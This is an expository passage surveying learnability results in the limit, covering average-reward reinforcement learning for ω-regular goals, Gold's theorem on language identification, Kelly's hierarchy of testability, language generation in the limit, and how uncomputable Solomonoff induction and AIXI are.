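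Discounted rewards are an example. If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the rewards after step 459 together contribute less than 1% of the maximum total.

This result bounds only the number of samples. To bound computation as well, the 2023 paper assumes that the objective is computable, meaning that a program can approximate a history's score as closely as desired. Such a program reads only finitely many steps before it outputs an approximation, so a computable objective is also continuous. Computability is sufficient for bounding computation, but not necessary.

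It also fits the earlier theorem. A yes-or-no goal gives only the scores 0 and 1. If such a goal is uniformly continuous, taking ε = 1/2 gives an H such that any two histories that agree on the first H steps have the same score. So the goal is finitary.

Replacing a goal with a discounted version makes it learnable, but the guarantee then applies only to the discounted version. In the two-button environment with p at one in a million, suppose reaching h at step t is worth 0.99<sup>t</sup>. The right button is then worth about 0.0001 and the wrong button is worth 0. With ε = 0.01, both buttons count as near-optimal, so an algorithm can meet the PAC standard with a policy that is certain to end up in q.

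### Translating goals into average rewards

The long-run average reward per step doesn't favour the near future. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) translate every ω-regular goal into an average reward. An ω-regular goal is one that a machine with finitely many internal states can track, and every LTL goal is ω-regular. Rajeev Alur and colleagues had already shown that no translation into discounted rewards always preserves the best policies.

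Rewards that depend only on the latest move aren't enough. For example, if a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once, a car that does so and then circles at home forever gets the same long-run average reward as one that never leaves home, because finitely many steps don't affect the average. Le and colleagues therefore use a reward machine, whose rewards also depend on an internal state. Here the state records whether the car has visited the station never, once or more than once, and the machine gives a reward of 1 per step only in the state "once".

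Rewarding the robot each time it waters the plants can lead to the wrong policy for a recurrence goal. Suppose one door always leads to a greenhouse where the robot can water once every ten steps. Another door leads with probability 1/2 to a greenhouse where it can water at every step, and otherwise to a desert. The first door gives an average of 0.1 rewards per step and the second 0.5, so the robot takes the second, although only the first is certain to meet the goal.

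The solution is to give a reward of 1 for every step on a fixed route that keeps returning to the plants, however rarely, and to stop the reward if the robot leaves the route. The first door then has a value of 1 and the second 0.5. The robot doesn't know in advance which routes exist, so the machine also has to record every transition the robot has seen, which makes the machine exponentially large.

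To learn a policy with the best average reward, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, and a PAC algorithm looks for a policy within 1/k of the best, failing with probability at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum (at most about 1.64), so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the tolerance is small enough, every successful round produces a policy with the best possible average reward.

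So with probability 1, every policy from some round k<sub>0</sub> onward is optimal. In the two-button environment, the early rounds don't look far enough ahead for it to matter which button is right, but the later ones do. However, k<sub>0</sub> depends on p, and the algorithm never signals that it has reached k<sub>0</sub>. Le and colleagues note that they can't give a time limit for their algorithm, because average rewards aren't PAC-learnable either.

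### Learning in a single life

That algorithm needs a simulator in which it can try each action any number of times. Many real agents have only a single run in which to learn. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn without ever being reset to the start.

They make two main assumptions. The environment must be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out the cell with no way out and the rooms h and q. The goal must be an absolute liveness goal, meaning that adding any finite beginning to a successful history gives another successful history. "Water the plants again and again" and "eventually stay up for good" both qualify. Early mistakes can't ruin such a goal, and in a communicating environment the best policy meets it with probability either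 0 or 1.

A reward machine can create a dead end even if the environment has none. Suppose the goal is for a light to stay on for good or off for good. A machine that tracks this goal may enter a state for "on" from which it can't switch to "off". Kazemi and colleagues add a move that returns the machine to its first state, with a penalty, without moving the robot. They prove that a standard algorithm, differential Q-learning, then converges to a policy that maximises the probability of meeting the goal.

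The penalty has to be high enough to stop the agent from using this move forever. How high depends on the environment's unknown probabilities, so the theorem guarantees that a suitable penalty exists but does not give its value.

In their experiments, the method reliably converged to optimal policies without resets, including on tasks where earlier methods failed. When they allowed resets, its training time was competitive with those methods.

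They also give an example of how a long-run average can hide endless failure. Suppose the goal is for a light to eventually stay on for good. A robot that leaves it on for one step, turns it off, leaves it on for two steps, turns it off, and so on, never meets the goal, but it has the same long-run average as a robot that never turns the light off. The theorem avoids this problem because it covers only policies that take one fixed action in each combined state of the environment and the reward machine. Such policies can't produce ever longer intervals.

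Ever longer intervals can help an agent meet two objectives at once. Suppose a robot earns a point for each step at work, and a trip to water the plants takes two steps that earn nothing. If it waters after every 198 steps of work, it averages 0.99 points per step. If it makes each period of work longer than the last, its average approaches 1 and it still waters the plants infinitely often. No policy with finite memory can achieve both, though such a policy can water infinitely often and average as close to 1 as we like.

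### What convergence guarantees

If an algorithm is proven to converge, its policy will be optimal from some point on, provided the proof's assumptions hold and the algorithm runs forever. This property is useful because an algorithm without it may keep producing bad policies in some environments, however much data it gets.

But the guarantee doesn't imply that the current policy is good or better than yesterday's, and it doesn't bound how much longer we must wait. The theorem would still be true if we replaced the algorithm's first billion policies with random ones. Convergence is itself a persistence goal, because "there is a k<sub>0</sub> such that for all k ≥ k<sub>0</sub>, policy k is optimal" has the Σ2 form. The algorithm achieves this goal by design, but nobody can confirm from its output that it has converged.

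The guarantee also may not cover what the agent does while it learns. The convergence theorem for Differential Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that does this waters the plants infinitely often by exploring, so it meets that recurrence goal even if it never learns anything. But it also turns the light off infinitely often, so it never meets the persistence goal of leaving the light on for good. To meet that goal, it has to stop exploring and follow what it has learned, but the theorem doesn't establish when it can safely stop.

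Philosophers of science have long disputed whether a guarantee with no time limit is worth much. A user who needs a working robot by Friday needs something more, such as a known lower bound on the transition probabilities or a goal with a finite horizon. The user can also test the current policy, but a week of tests only measures its performance over a week.

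## Learning a law or a language from data: Gold and Kelly

A learner that only observes and guesses can't trap itself with an irreversible action, but there are still things it can't learn. In 1967, two years after his paper on limiting recursion, Gold published *Language Identification in the Limit*, which models learning a language from an endless stream of examples.

In this model, a language is any set of strings over a finite alphabet. The learner knows which languages are possible but not which one is right. It receives the strings of the right language one at a time, forever. The strings can come in any order and can repeat, but every string in the language must appear at least once, and no others may. Gold called such a sequence a text.

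After each string, the learner guesses a language. It identifies a language in the limit if, on every text for that language, its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. It identifies a class of languages if it identifies every language in the class.

Suppose the only letter is a. Let L<sub>1</sub> contain just the string a, let L<sub>2</sub> contain a and aa, let L<sub>3</sub> contain a, aa and aaa, and so on. Let L<sub>∞</sub> contain all of these strings. A learner that always guesses the smallest language containing everything it has seen identifies every L<sub>n</sub>, because it eventually sees the longest string in L<sub>n</sub>. But if the right language is L<sub>∞</sub>, this learner guesses a finite language at every step, so it is always wrong.

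As a compromise, the learner could guess L<sub>∞</sub> whenever the latest string is longer than all the earlier ones, and otherwise guess the smallest language that fits. This still identifies every L<sub>n</sub>. It also gets L<sub>∞</sub> right on the text a, aa, aaa, …, where each string is longer than the ones before it. But if each string comes twice, the learner guesses L<sub>∞</sub> on the first copy and the smallest language that fits on the second, so it never settles on L<sub>∞</sub>.

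| Step | String | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | L<sub>∞</sub> |
| 2 | a | L<sub>1</sub> |
| 3 | aa | L<sub>∞</sub> |
| 4 | aa | L<sub>2</sub> |
| 5 | aaa | L<sub>∞</sub> |
| 6 | aaa | L<sub>3</sub> |

The guess changes at every step and never settles.

### Why no learner succeeds

Gold proved that no learner can identify a class of languages from a text if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language.

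Let L be the infinite language, with strings s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>3</sub> and so on, and suppose that a learner identifies every finite language. We present s<sub>1</sub> repeatedly. If we did this forever, the sequence would be a text for the language containing only s<sub>1</sub>, so the learner must guess that language at some point. When it does, we switch to repeating s<sub>2</sub>. The sequence so far, followed by s<sub>2</sub> forever, is a text for the language containing s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, so the learner must eventually guess that language. Then we switch to s<sub>3</sub>, and so on.

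The whole sequence contains every string of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. But the learner guesses finite languages infinitely many times on this text, so it doesn't identify L.

The proof applies to any learner, computable or not. A learner with a halting oracle would fail in the same way, because the strings it has seen don't contain the information it needs. On a text, "the language is infinite" means that for every m, a string longer than m appears at some step. This has the same Π2 form as the goal of watering the plants forever.

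Gold also considered an informant, who goes through all possible strings and labels each one as inside or outside the language. With an informant, "the language is L<sub>∞</sub>" is a Π1 hypothesis, since a single string labelled "outside" refutes it. The learner can list the possible languages and always guess the first one that agrees with the labels so far. Every wrong language disagrees with the right one about some string, so the labels eventually eliminate every wrong language earlier in the list. Gold found that the context-sensitive languages, a very large class, are learnable from an informant. Even the much smaller class of regular languages isn't learnable from a text, because that class includes all finite languages and some infinite ones.

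Cognitive scientists were very interested in the theorem because many of them think children hear examples of their language but few corrections. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) lists prominent misreadings. The theorem applies even to languages made up only of strings of a's, though some writers thought it was about languages with complicated grammars. Whether a class of languages is learnable depends on how its languages are related. Any single language can be learned by a learner that always guesses it. An infinite class is also learnable if no two of its languages share a string, since one example then identifies the language.

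The theorem covers every function from finite sequences of strings to guesses, including learners with biases or limited memories, so these traits don't exempt children from it, as others thought. If children fit Gold's model, the languages they can learn don't form a class of this kind, but the theorem doesn't establish what restricts them. It also requires success on every text, including one designed to mislead the learner, and few parents choose their sentences to mislead a child.

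### Standards weaker than certainty

Gold's criterion is one of several criteria for success. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, consider a method that tests one hypothesis about an infinite sequence of observations. After each observation, it outputs 1 for "true", 0 for "false" or a question mark for "no conclusion". A method can succeed with certainty or only in the limit, and it can verify the hypothesis, refute it or do both, which they call deciding it. Verifying with certainty is the same as confirming in the sense used so far, and deciding with certainty is the same as settling. A method can also succeed gradually, by outputting fractions that get ever closer to 1 or 0.

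| Standard | What the method does | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify with certainty | announces 1 exactly when the hypothesis is true | Σ1 | some raven isn't black |
| Refute with certainty | announces 0 exactly when it is false | Π1 | every raven is black |
| Decide with certainty | both | Δ1 | the third raven is black |
| Verify in the limit | settles on 1 exactly when it is true | Σ2 | only finitely many swans are black |
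| Refute in the limit | settles on 0 exactly when it is false | Π2 | infinitely many swans are black |
| Decide in the limit | both | Δ2 | exactly two swans are black |
| Verify gradually | approaches 1 exactly when it is true | Π3 | the proportion of black swans converges to 1/2 |
| Refute gradually | approaches 0 exactly when it is false | Σ3 | the proportion of black swans doesn't converge to 1/2 |
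| Decide gradually | both | Δ2 | some swan is black and no raven is white |

The levels apply to methods that a program can carry out. Kelly and Schulte credit the first six to Gold and Putnam. They also point out that deciding gradually is no easier than deciding in the limit, because we can turn a gradual method into a limiting one by guessing "true" whenever its output is above 1/2.

The levels for gradual verification and refutation follow from the definitions. The outputs approach 1 if for every k there is a step n such that at every later step m, the output is within 1/k of 1. This condition has three alternating quantifiers, starting with "for every", so any hypothesis that a program can verify gradually is Π3.

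Conversely, a Π3 hypothesis requires that for every k, some Σ2 condition C<sub>k</sub> holds. For each C<sub>k</sub>, the method keeps the smallest witness it hasn't yet refuted, and replaces it when it is refuted. If C<sub>k</sub> is true, the method replaces its witness only finitely often. At step t, the method outputs 1 − 1/k, where k is the smallest number below t whose witness it has just replaced, or t if there is none. If all the conditions are true, the method eventually stops replacing the witness for each k, so the output approaches 1. If C<sub>5</sub> is false, the method replaces its witness infinitely often, so the output falls to 4/5 or lower infinitely often. For the proportion of black swans, an even simpler method is to output 1 minus the distance between the proportion so far and 1/2.

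Experience can refute Π1 hypotheses, and the table shows that it can also help us assess some hypotheses above Π1, though with weaker guarantees. For example, a method that outputs 0 at each black swan and 1 at each white one verifies in the limit that only finitely many swans are black. But if every thousandth swan is black, the hypothesis is false and the method still outputs 1 for 99.9% of swans, so a user can't infer much from a long run of 1s.

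Deciding gradually also differs from the other kinds of deciding in that a program that gradually verifies a hypothesis and one that gradually refutes it can't always be combined into one that gradually decides it. If one program can verify a hypothesis in the limit and another can refute it in the limit, we can combine them into a program that decides it in the limit, as in the proof of Putnam's Theorem 1. But since Π2 lies inside both Π3 and Σ3, one program can gradually verify that infinitely many swans are black and another can gradually refute it, though no single program can do both.

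Background knowledge can make a hypothesis easier to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives an example in which either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of swans contradicts either hypothesis, because any exceptions so far may be the only ones, so a scientist who waits for a contradiction would never give up the false one. A scientist who instead switches whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the other colour will eventually settle on the true hypothesis. If the scientist starts with "nearly all black" and sees 30 black swans followed by only white ones, the switch comes at the 71st white swan. Each hypothesis is only Σ2 in general, but assuming that one of the two is true makes each the other's negation, so both become Δ2.

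### Unfinished computations and unfinished data

David Hume distinguished matters of fact, which we learn from experience, from relations of ideas, which we can establish by thought alone. Nobody blames people for being uncertain whether bread will always nourish them, but standard theories of rationality assume that an ideal reasoner knows all logical and mathematical truths, including whether a given program ever halts.

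Kelly (2003), in *Uncomputability*, argues that these two kinds of uncertainty are analogous. "Bread will always nourish" and "this program will never halt" are both universal claims that a single event could refute and no finite number of events can confirm. His Carnegie Mellon University profile page, *Kevin Kelly*, gives the example of a cursor that has been blinking for an hour, when the answer might still appear in the next second.

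The mathematics supports Kelly, because the first six levels in the table stay the same if we replace observations with the steps of a computation. He therefore recommends treating uncomputable problems as many philosophers treat science, as an inquiry that converges to the truth without any signal that it has done so. A reviewer of *Uncomputability* (2004) wrote that the comparison "comes as no surprise to computability theorists", and Kelly credits the basic idea to Putnam and Gold. His own contribution is mostly the philosophical conclusion that Hume drew his line in the wrong place.

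Knowing that mathematical facts are necessary doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether a program halts or runs forever. This answers the objection that a program that runs forever couldn't have halted, whereas bread could stop nourishing us tomorrow.

A more serious difference is that some general claims in mathematics can be proved. We can prove that a program that starts at 0 and keeps adding 2 never reaches an odd number, and Alpöge's proof covers every case of the Riemann hypothesis. Eating any number of loaves cannot prove that bread will always nourish us. Kelly could reply that observations can also establish a general claim if we assume enough. For example, if we assume that all ravens have the same colour, seeing one raven tells us the colour of them all. But an assumption strong enough to guarantee that tomorrow's bread will nourish us is itself a generalisation from experience,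 so Hume's problem applies to it too. Most mathematicians accept the axioms of arithmetic without relying on a generalisation of this kind.

However, no sound formal system proves every true statement of the form "this program never halts". A reasoner that has to deal with all programs will therefore meet some that never halt, but for which its only evidence is that they have not halted so far.

The analogy works best between a single empirical hypothesis and a whole family of programs. A method for testing "bread will always nourish" has to work for infinitely many possible futures, just as a method for the halting problem has to work for infinitely many programs. But whether one particular program halts has only one right answer, and some one-line program prints it. For a single conjecture, looking for a proof may be much better than checking more cases.

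*Computational Epistemology*, a Carnegie Mellon University page about this research, compares the empirical problem to an infinite noodle and the halting problem to a hard sweet that fits in the mouth but never dissolves. It accepts that the two problems differ but treats the difference as minor, since nobody finishes either the noodle or the sweet. The difference does matter to an agent with a halting oracle, which could solve the halting problem but not the empirical one.

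### Testing a theory without computing its predictions

The obvious way for a computer to test a theory is to compute its predictions and compare them with the data. Kelly and Schulte proved that a computer can sometimes test a theory even if no program can compute the theory's predictions.

For example, a device might display a number each day. According to the theory, the number on day k is 0 if the kth program in some list runs forever, and otherwise it is the number of steps the program takes to halt. No program can compute all these predictions, because such a program would decide the halting problem.

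But a program can refute the theory with certainty, because it can eventually detect any wrong number. If the device displays 12 on day k, the tester runs the kth program for 12 steps and checks that it halts at exactly the twelfth. If the device displays 0, the tester starts the kth program and keeps it running alongside the others for as long as the test lasts. If that program ever halts, the theory is false.

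This works because the numbers are hard to find but easy to check. If the device could display only "halts" or "never halts", we might never detect a false "halts". Kelly and Schulte show that no program can verify this version of the theory even in the limit, although a program can refute it in the limit.

More generally, suppose a theory predicts every observation and there are only finitely many possible observations each day. If a program can refute the theory with certainty, another program can compute its predictions. The second program goes through all possible sequences of observations in order of length and discards those that the first program rejects. By König's lemma, for any given day, all surviving sequences that are long enough agree on that day's observation, which is the theory's prediction. With infinitely many possible observations each day, the program can't check every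 sequence of a given length.

Kelly and Schulte's own example is much more extreme. Their theory's predictions encode the truth about every statement in the arithmetical hierarchy, so they lie above all its levels. Yet an ordinary program can refute the theory with certainty. The program checks the observations against one another, using a number included in each one to determine where to look for support. Some of the relevant observations come later, so the program may have to wait for new data before it can detect that the old data contradict the theory.

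The delay is unavoidable. In the simple example, a tester that always rejected the theory as soon as the data contradicted it would have to determine, on seeing a 0, whether the kth program halts. Bayesian updating, which also underlies Solomonoff induction and AIXI, gives a hypothesis probability 0 as soon as the data rule it out. Kelly and Schulte conclude that no Bayesian method definable in arithmetic can gradually decide their theory on every sequence of data. But each such method succeeds with probability 1 according to its own prior, and they let the reader judge whether that is good enough. They also leave open whether any hypothesis of real interest to science behaves like this.

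### What to believe in the meantime

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Wesley Salmon's objection that convergence in the limit is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. For example, Philip could see a billion green emeralds, predict that the next one will be blue, and still converge to the truth, if he makes such predictions only finitely often. The objection is correct about convergence alone, so defenders of the approach have added further requirements.

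One is speed, which Niyogi and Berwick (1996) studied by calculating how many examples a learner needs to reach the right grammar with high probability. In some cases the number is unbounded, so the older results on unlearnable classes are a special case. The number depends on how often each example appears. Suppose the right language is L<sub>3</sub> and the learner guesses the smallest language that fits the examples so far. If the three strings are equally likely at each step, 12 examples are enough for a 99% chance of seeing aaa and getting the language right. If aaa has a probability of one in a million, the learner needs about 4.6 million examples.

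Another requirement, which doesn't involve probabilities, is to change one's mind as rarely as possible. Suppose either all emeralds are green, or they are green up to some point and blue from then on. Someone who guesses "always green" until a blue one appears changes their mind at most once. Suppose instead that Philip guesses after one green emerald that they will be blue from the fourth onwards. If they stay green, he must eventually switch to "always green" to converge to the truth. If a blue one then appears, he has to change his mind a second time.

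This leads to a version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ranking of hypotheses that doesn't depend on how we word them. Hypotheses that some finite set of observations could confirm get rank 0. We remove those from the list, give rank 1 to the hypotheses that observations could confirm if the remaining ones were the only possibilities, and repeat. The simplest hypotheses have the highest rank.

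Suppose L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub> and L<sub>3</sub> are the only possible languages. Seeing aaa confirms L<sub>3</sub>, so L<sub>3</sub> has rank 0. If L<sub>3</sub> were removed, seeing aa would confirm L<sub>2</sub>, so L<sub>2</sub> has rank 1. L<sub>1</sub> then has rank 2. The simplest hypothesis is therefore the smallest language that fits the data, and a learner that always guesses that language changes its mind at most twice. A learner that starts with L<sub>3</sub> may have to change its mind three times, to L<sub>1</sub>, then L<sub>2</sub>, then back to L<sub>3</sub>.

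The general theorem is that a method can guarantee at most n mind changes exactly when this procedure gives every hypothesis a rank of n or less. A method that guarantees the smallest possible n adopts a hypothesis only when it is the uniquely simplest one that fits the data. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, justifies the razor by the number of mind changes it avoids on the way to the truth, which doesn't require the truth to be simple.

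The same reasoning applies to particle physics. Oliver Schulte studied a method that adopts whichever conservation laws rule out the most unobserved reactions. With n known particles, the method changes its conjecture at most n times. On the available data, it makes exactly the same predictions as the conservation laws physicists use, such as conservation of charge and baryon number.

On these replies, requiring convergence constrains what a learner guesses in the short run, but less than the encyclopedia suggests when it calls the result "a complete prescription". The theorem allows a method to make no guess, so a learner could stay silent for the first billion emeralds, then guess "always green", and still change its mind at most once. We can rule this out by also asking for the earliest possible convergence, since guessing "always green" from the start is never slower and sometimes faster.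 But there is still no deadline for convergence, because the first blue emerald can come at any time.

Counting mind changes also doesn't help when there is no limit on them, as with the swans or with all the languages L<sub>n</sub> together. For such cases, Konstantin Genin and Kelly count only the changes from a true hypothesis to a false one. A learner that guesses the smallest L<sub>n</sub> that fits never makes such a change. But suppose a learner jumps to L<sub>5</sub> after seeing the string a. If it keeps seeing only that string, it has to retreat to L<sub>1</sub>, and if the language is really L<sub>5</sub>, it has abandoned the truth. This standard is weaker for the emeralds, because Philip can make any finite number of false predictions about when they will turn blue without abandoning a true hypothesis.

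### Generating a language without identifying it

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan gave the learner a different task, which they called language generation in the limit. The learner still sees a text for an unknown language, as in Gold's model, but at each step it outputs a string instead of guessing the language. It succeeds if, from some step on, every output belongs to the language and hasn't yet appeared in the text. All the languages have to be infinite, or the learner could run out of new strings.

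They proved that one learner can do this for every language in any countable list of infinite languages, as *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) recounts. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls the result surprising because the results on identification are largely negative.

In the proof, a language is consistent if it contains every string in the text so far. At step t, the learner looks at the first t languages in the list and marks each consistent language that is contained in every consistent language before it. It then outputs a new string from the last marked language.

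Suppose the fifth language is the right one. If an earlier language doesn't contain all of it, some string in the text eventually makes that language inconsistent. Once this has happened to every such language, the fifth is contained in all the consistent languages before it, so it stays marked forever. The last marked language is then either the fifth or a later one contained in the fifth, so the output is correct either way.

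No program can check in general whether one language contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore also gave an algorithm that only needs to check whether a given string belongs to a given language.

To compare this with identification, let M<sub>n</sub> contain the strings of up to n a's and all strings of b's, and let M<sub>∞</sub> contain all strings of a's and all strings of b's. Gold's argument shows that no learner can identify this class. Suppose the list is M<sub>∞</sub>, M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>, … and the text is b, a, bb, aa, bbb, aaa and so on. The last marked language is M<sub>1</sub> after a, M<sub>2</sub> after aa, and M<sub>3</sub> after aaa. It keeps changing and is never M<sub>∞</sub>, the right language, but every string the learner takes from it is correct.

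The learner could succeed on this whole class by outputting only b's, so avoiding false strings doesn't require covering much of the language. If the strings the learner could output had to be exactly those of the right language, it would have to identify the language after all. In 2025, Kleinberg and Fan Wei studied requirements between these two extremes. They proved that with the strings in a fixed order, a learner can always make its outputs cover at least half of the language in the long run, and that no learner can guarantee more. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* finds a gap between the best breadth possible for each language separately and the breadth one learner can guarantee for a whole family.

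Researchers have also studied when the errors stop, which in general depends on both the language and the text. Li, Raman and Tewari defined two stricter standards in 2025, which *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes. For non-uniform generation, the time can't depend on the text, and for uniform generation it can't depend on the language either. Outputting only b's meets both standards for the languages M<sub>n</sub> and M<sub>∞</sub>, since it never makes an error.

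Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem covers only countable lists. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) characterises exactly which families allow generation, including uncountable ones. It also proves that whenever generation is possible, a learner can do it using only the set of strings seen so far, without knowing their order or how often each has appeared. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) drops the requirement that errors eventually stop and measures the learner's precision (how many of its outputs are correct) and recall (how much of the language they cover).

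Restricting the learner's memory makes the task harder even with very few languages. Suppose the learner must name a language from the family at each step, and from some step on, every language it names must be contained in the correct language. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) gives an example with three languages in which a learner that remembers only its previous choice can't succeed.

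*GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of formal proofs about generation, uses the same three languages for a different problem, in which the learner's own earlier outputs can appear among its examples. No deterministic learner can succeed on the three languages in this setting, even with unlimited memory, because a string in the data may be one of the learner's own earlier mistakes.

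## AIXI: how uncomputable the ideal reward maximiser is

AIXI has to choose actions, whereas the learners in the previous section only had to guess a language or produce strings. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to answer what an agent with unlimited computing power should do in an unknown world. AIXI considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

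No program can do this. Leike and Hutter (2017) work out how uncomputable the task is in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, which combines the results of two papers they published in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2018. The answer depends on whether the agent may settle for slightly less than the best and on how it values a future in which the world ends.

### Solomonoff's prior

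AIXI's way of learning comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed a general method for predicting sequences in 1964. Take a universal machine, which can run every program, and feed it a program made of random coin tosses. The machine prints symbols one at a time and can't erase them. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), is the probability that its output begins with the string x. A program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so M(x) is the sum of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> over all the programs whose output begins with x. (The length counts only the bits that the machine needs in order to print x.)

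If a 20-bit program prints zeros forever, it adds 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million, to the prior probability of every string of zeros, however long. A patternless string of a million symbols gets almost none, because even the shortest program that prints it is about a million bits long.

The predicted probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a computable random process generates the data, these predictions converge to the true probabilities. For binary data, the expected sum of the squared errors in the predicted probability of a 1 is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the expected sum over infinitely many predictions is at most about 350.

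A program can approximate M(x) from below by dovetailing. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> each time a program of length ℓ finishes printing x. The running total never falls and approaches M(x), so "M(x) > q" is a Σ1 condition. But the program cannot compute how far the total still is from M(x).

If M were computable, we could write a program that always prints a next symbol to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. After t symbols, M would give the program's output a probability of at most 2<sup>−t</sup>. But if the program has 500 bits, it contributes 2<sup>−500</sup> to the probability M gives its output, however long that output is, and this contradicts the bound at t = 501.

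Predictions are one level harder than the prior. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x), and a program can only approximate both numbers from below. The estimated ratio rises when the estimate of the numerator rises and falls when that of the denominator does, but it still converges, so the predictions are Δ2. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that they are neither Σ1 nor Π1.

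### Probability that goes missing

Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Suppose the programs that print x have a total weight of 0.5. Those that go on to print 0 have a weight of 0.3, those that go on to print 1 have 0.1, and those that never print anything more have the other 0.1. The two continuations then have a total weight of 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for x.

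A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semimeasure, and one that never loses any is a probability measure. A natural reading of the lost probability is that, after x, the observations have a 20% chance of ending.

Programs that stop printing are hard to exclude from the prior, because "p prints forever" is a Π2 condition, just like "the server answers every request". Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines, a prior restricted to programs that print forever isn't even limit computable. Rescaling the prior instead keeps it limit computable. In the example, rescaling would raise the two predictions from 60% and 20% to 75% and 25%.

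### From predicting to acting

For AIXI, an environment assigns a probability to each series of observations and rewards, given the agent's actions. AIXI's prior is a weighted mixture, called ξ, of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. The weight of an environment is proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length of its shortest description. These environments are semimeasures too. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability measures, so the others can't be filtered out.

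The value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected future rewards:

V = (γ<sub>t</sub> · E[r<sub>t</sub>] + γ<sub>t+1</sub> · E[r<sub>t+1</sub>] + …) / (γ<sub>t</sub> + γ<sub>t+1</sub> + …)

Here γ<sub>k</sub> is the discount weight of step k and E[r<sub>k</sub>] is the expected reward at that step, counting the reward as 0 if the world has already ended. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so values do too. AIXI is a policy with the highest possible value in ξ after every history.

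A program can find the best value up to some horizon by working backwards as in minimax, but averaging over observations instead of taking the opponent's best reply. Rewards are never negative, so this value can only grow as the horizon moves further away, and the program can approximate its limit from below. But it must also divide by the probability of the history so far, which it can also only approximate from below. The best value is therefore Δ2, for the same reason that Solomonoff's predictions are.

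### What an exact tie costs

Knowing the values of all actions to any desired precision is not enough to choose the best one.

Suppose an agent sees the text of a program p and has to choose one of two machines, L and R, which both run p. If p stops with output "L" at step s, machine L gives one point of reward at every step from then on and machine R never gives any. If p stops with output "R", the reverse happens. Otherwise, neither machine ever gives a reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a machine that starts giving rewards at step s has a value of 0.99<sup>s</sup>.

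A program can calculate both values as precisely as we like by running p for long enough. But no program can always choose a best machine. If a program C could, we could write a program p that runs C on p's own text and then outputs the machine that C doesn't choose. Only that other machine would give a reward, so C would not have chosen a best machine.

If p never stops, both machines are equally good, so it doesn't matter which one C chooses. But C can't distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference that it hasn't found yet. An agent that can revise its choice avoids this problem by starting with L and switching if p outputs "R". So the values are computable here, but the best policy is only limit computable.

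Leike and Hutter prove that if the best values are Δn, then some best policy is Δn+1. They put the actions in a fixed order of preference to break ties. The policy takes action a if a is strictly better than every action ahead of it in the order and at least as good as every action behind it. "Strictly better" is a Σn condition and "at least as good" is Πn, so the combination is Δn+1. AIXI's values are Δ2, so AIXI itself is Δ3.

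Sometimes the tie-breaking order makes a policy hard to compute. In one environment used in the hardness proof, action β always gives 1 point per step forever. Action α does the same if program n halts on a randomly chosen input, and otherwise the world ends. The two actions are equally good only if program n halts on every input, so an agent that prefers α in ties must settle a Π2-complete question. But a one-line program that always takes β also achieves the highest possible value, so the difficulty in this environment comes from the tie-breaking rule.

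### Settling for nearly the best

An agent that only has to be ε-optimal doesn't need to detect ties. With the two machines and ε = 0.01, it can run p for 459 steps. If p hasn't stopped by then, whatever reward the machines give later is worth less than 0.01, so either choice is ε-optimal. In general, if the agent knows its environment, the environment is a computable probability measure, and the discount is computable, then some ε-optimal policy is computable.

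AIXI's values are only limit computable, so an ε-optimal version has to revise its choices. If two actions are tied, the estimates of their values may cross infinitely often, and an agent that always follows the higher estimate might never settle. If it switches to another action only when that action's estimate is higher by some fixed margin, it settles after finitely many changes. The resulting policy is Δ2, one level below exact AIXI. Leike and Hutter round the values instead of using a margin.

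Small losses can still add up. Suppose pressing a button earns one point per step from then on, and each step of waiting lowers the value by 1%. An agent that tolerates a 5% loss on every decision can wait at every step and never press. Leike and Hutter's proof bounds only the loss on a single decision, but their result holds if the tolerance shrinks over time. If it halves at every step, for example, the total loss is finite and can be made as small as we like.

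### Rewards in a world that ends

The levels so far apply to the value function defined above, which Leike and Hutter call recursive. Hutter's slightly different original definition counts the rewards up to a horizon m only in histories that last until m, and then lets m grow without limit. If the world ends, none of the rewards the agent received before the end count.

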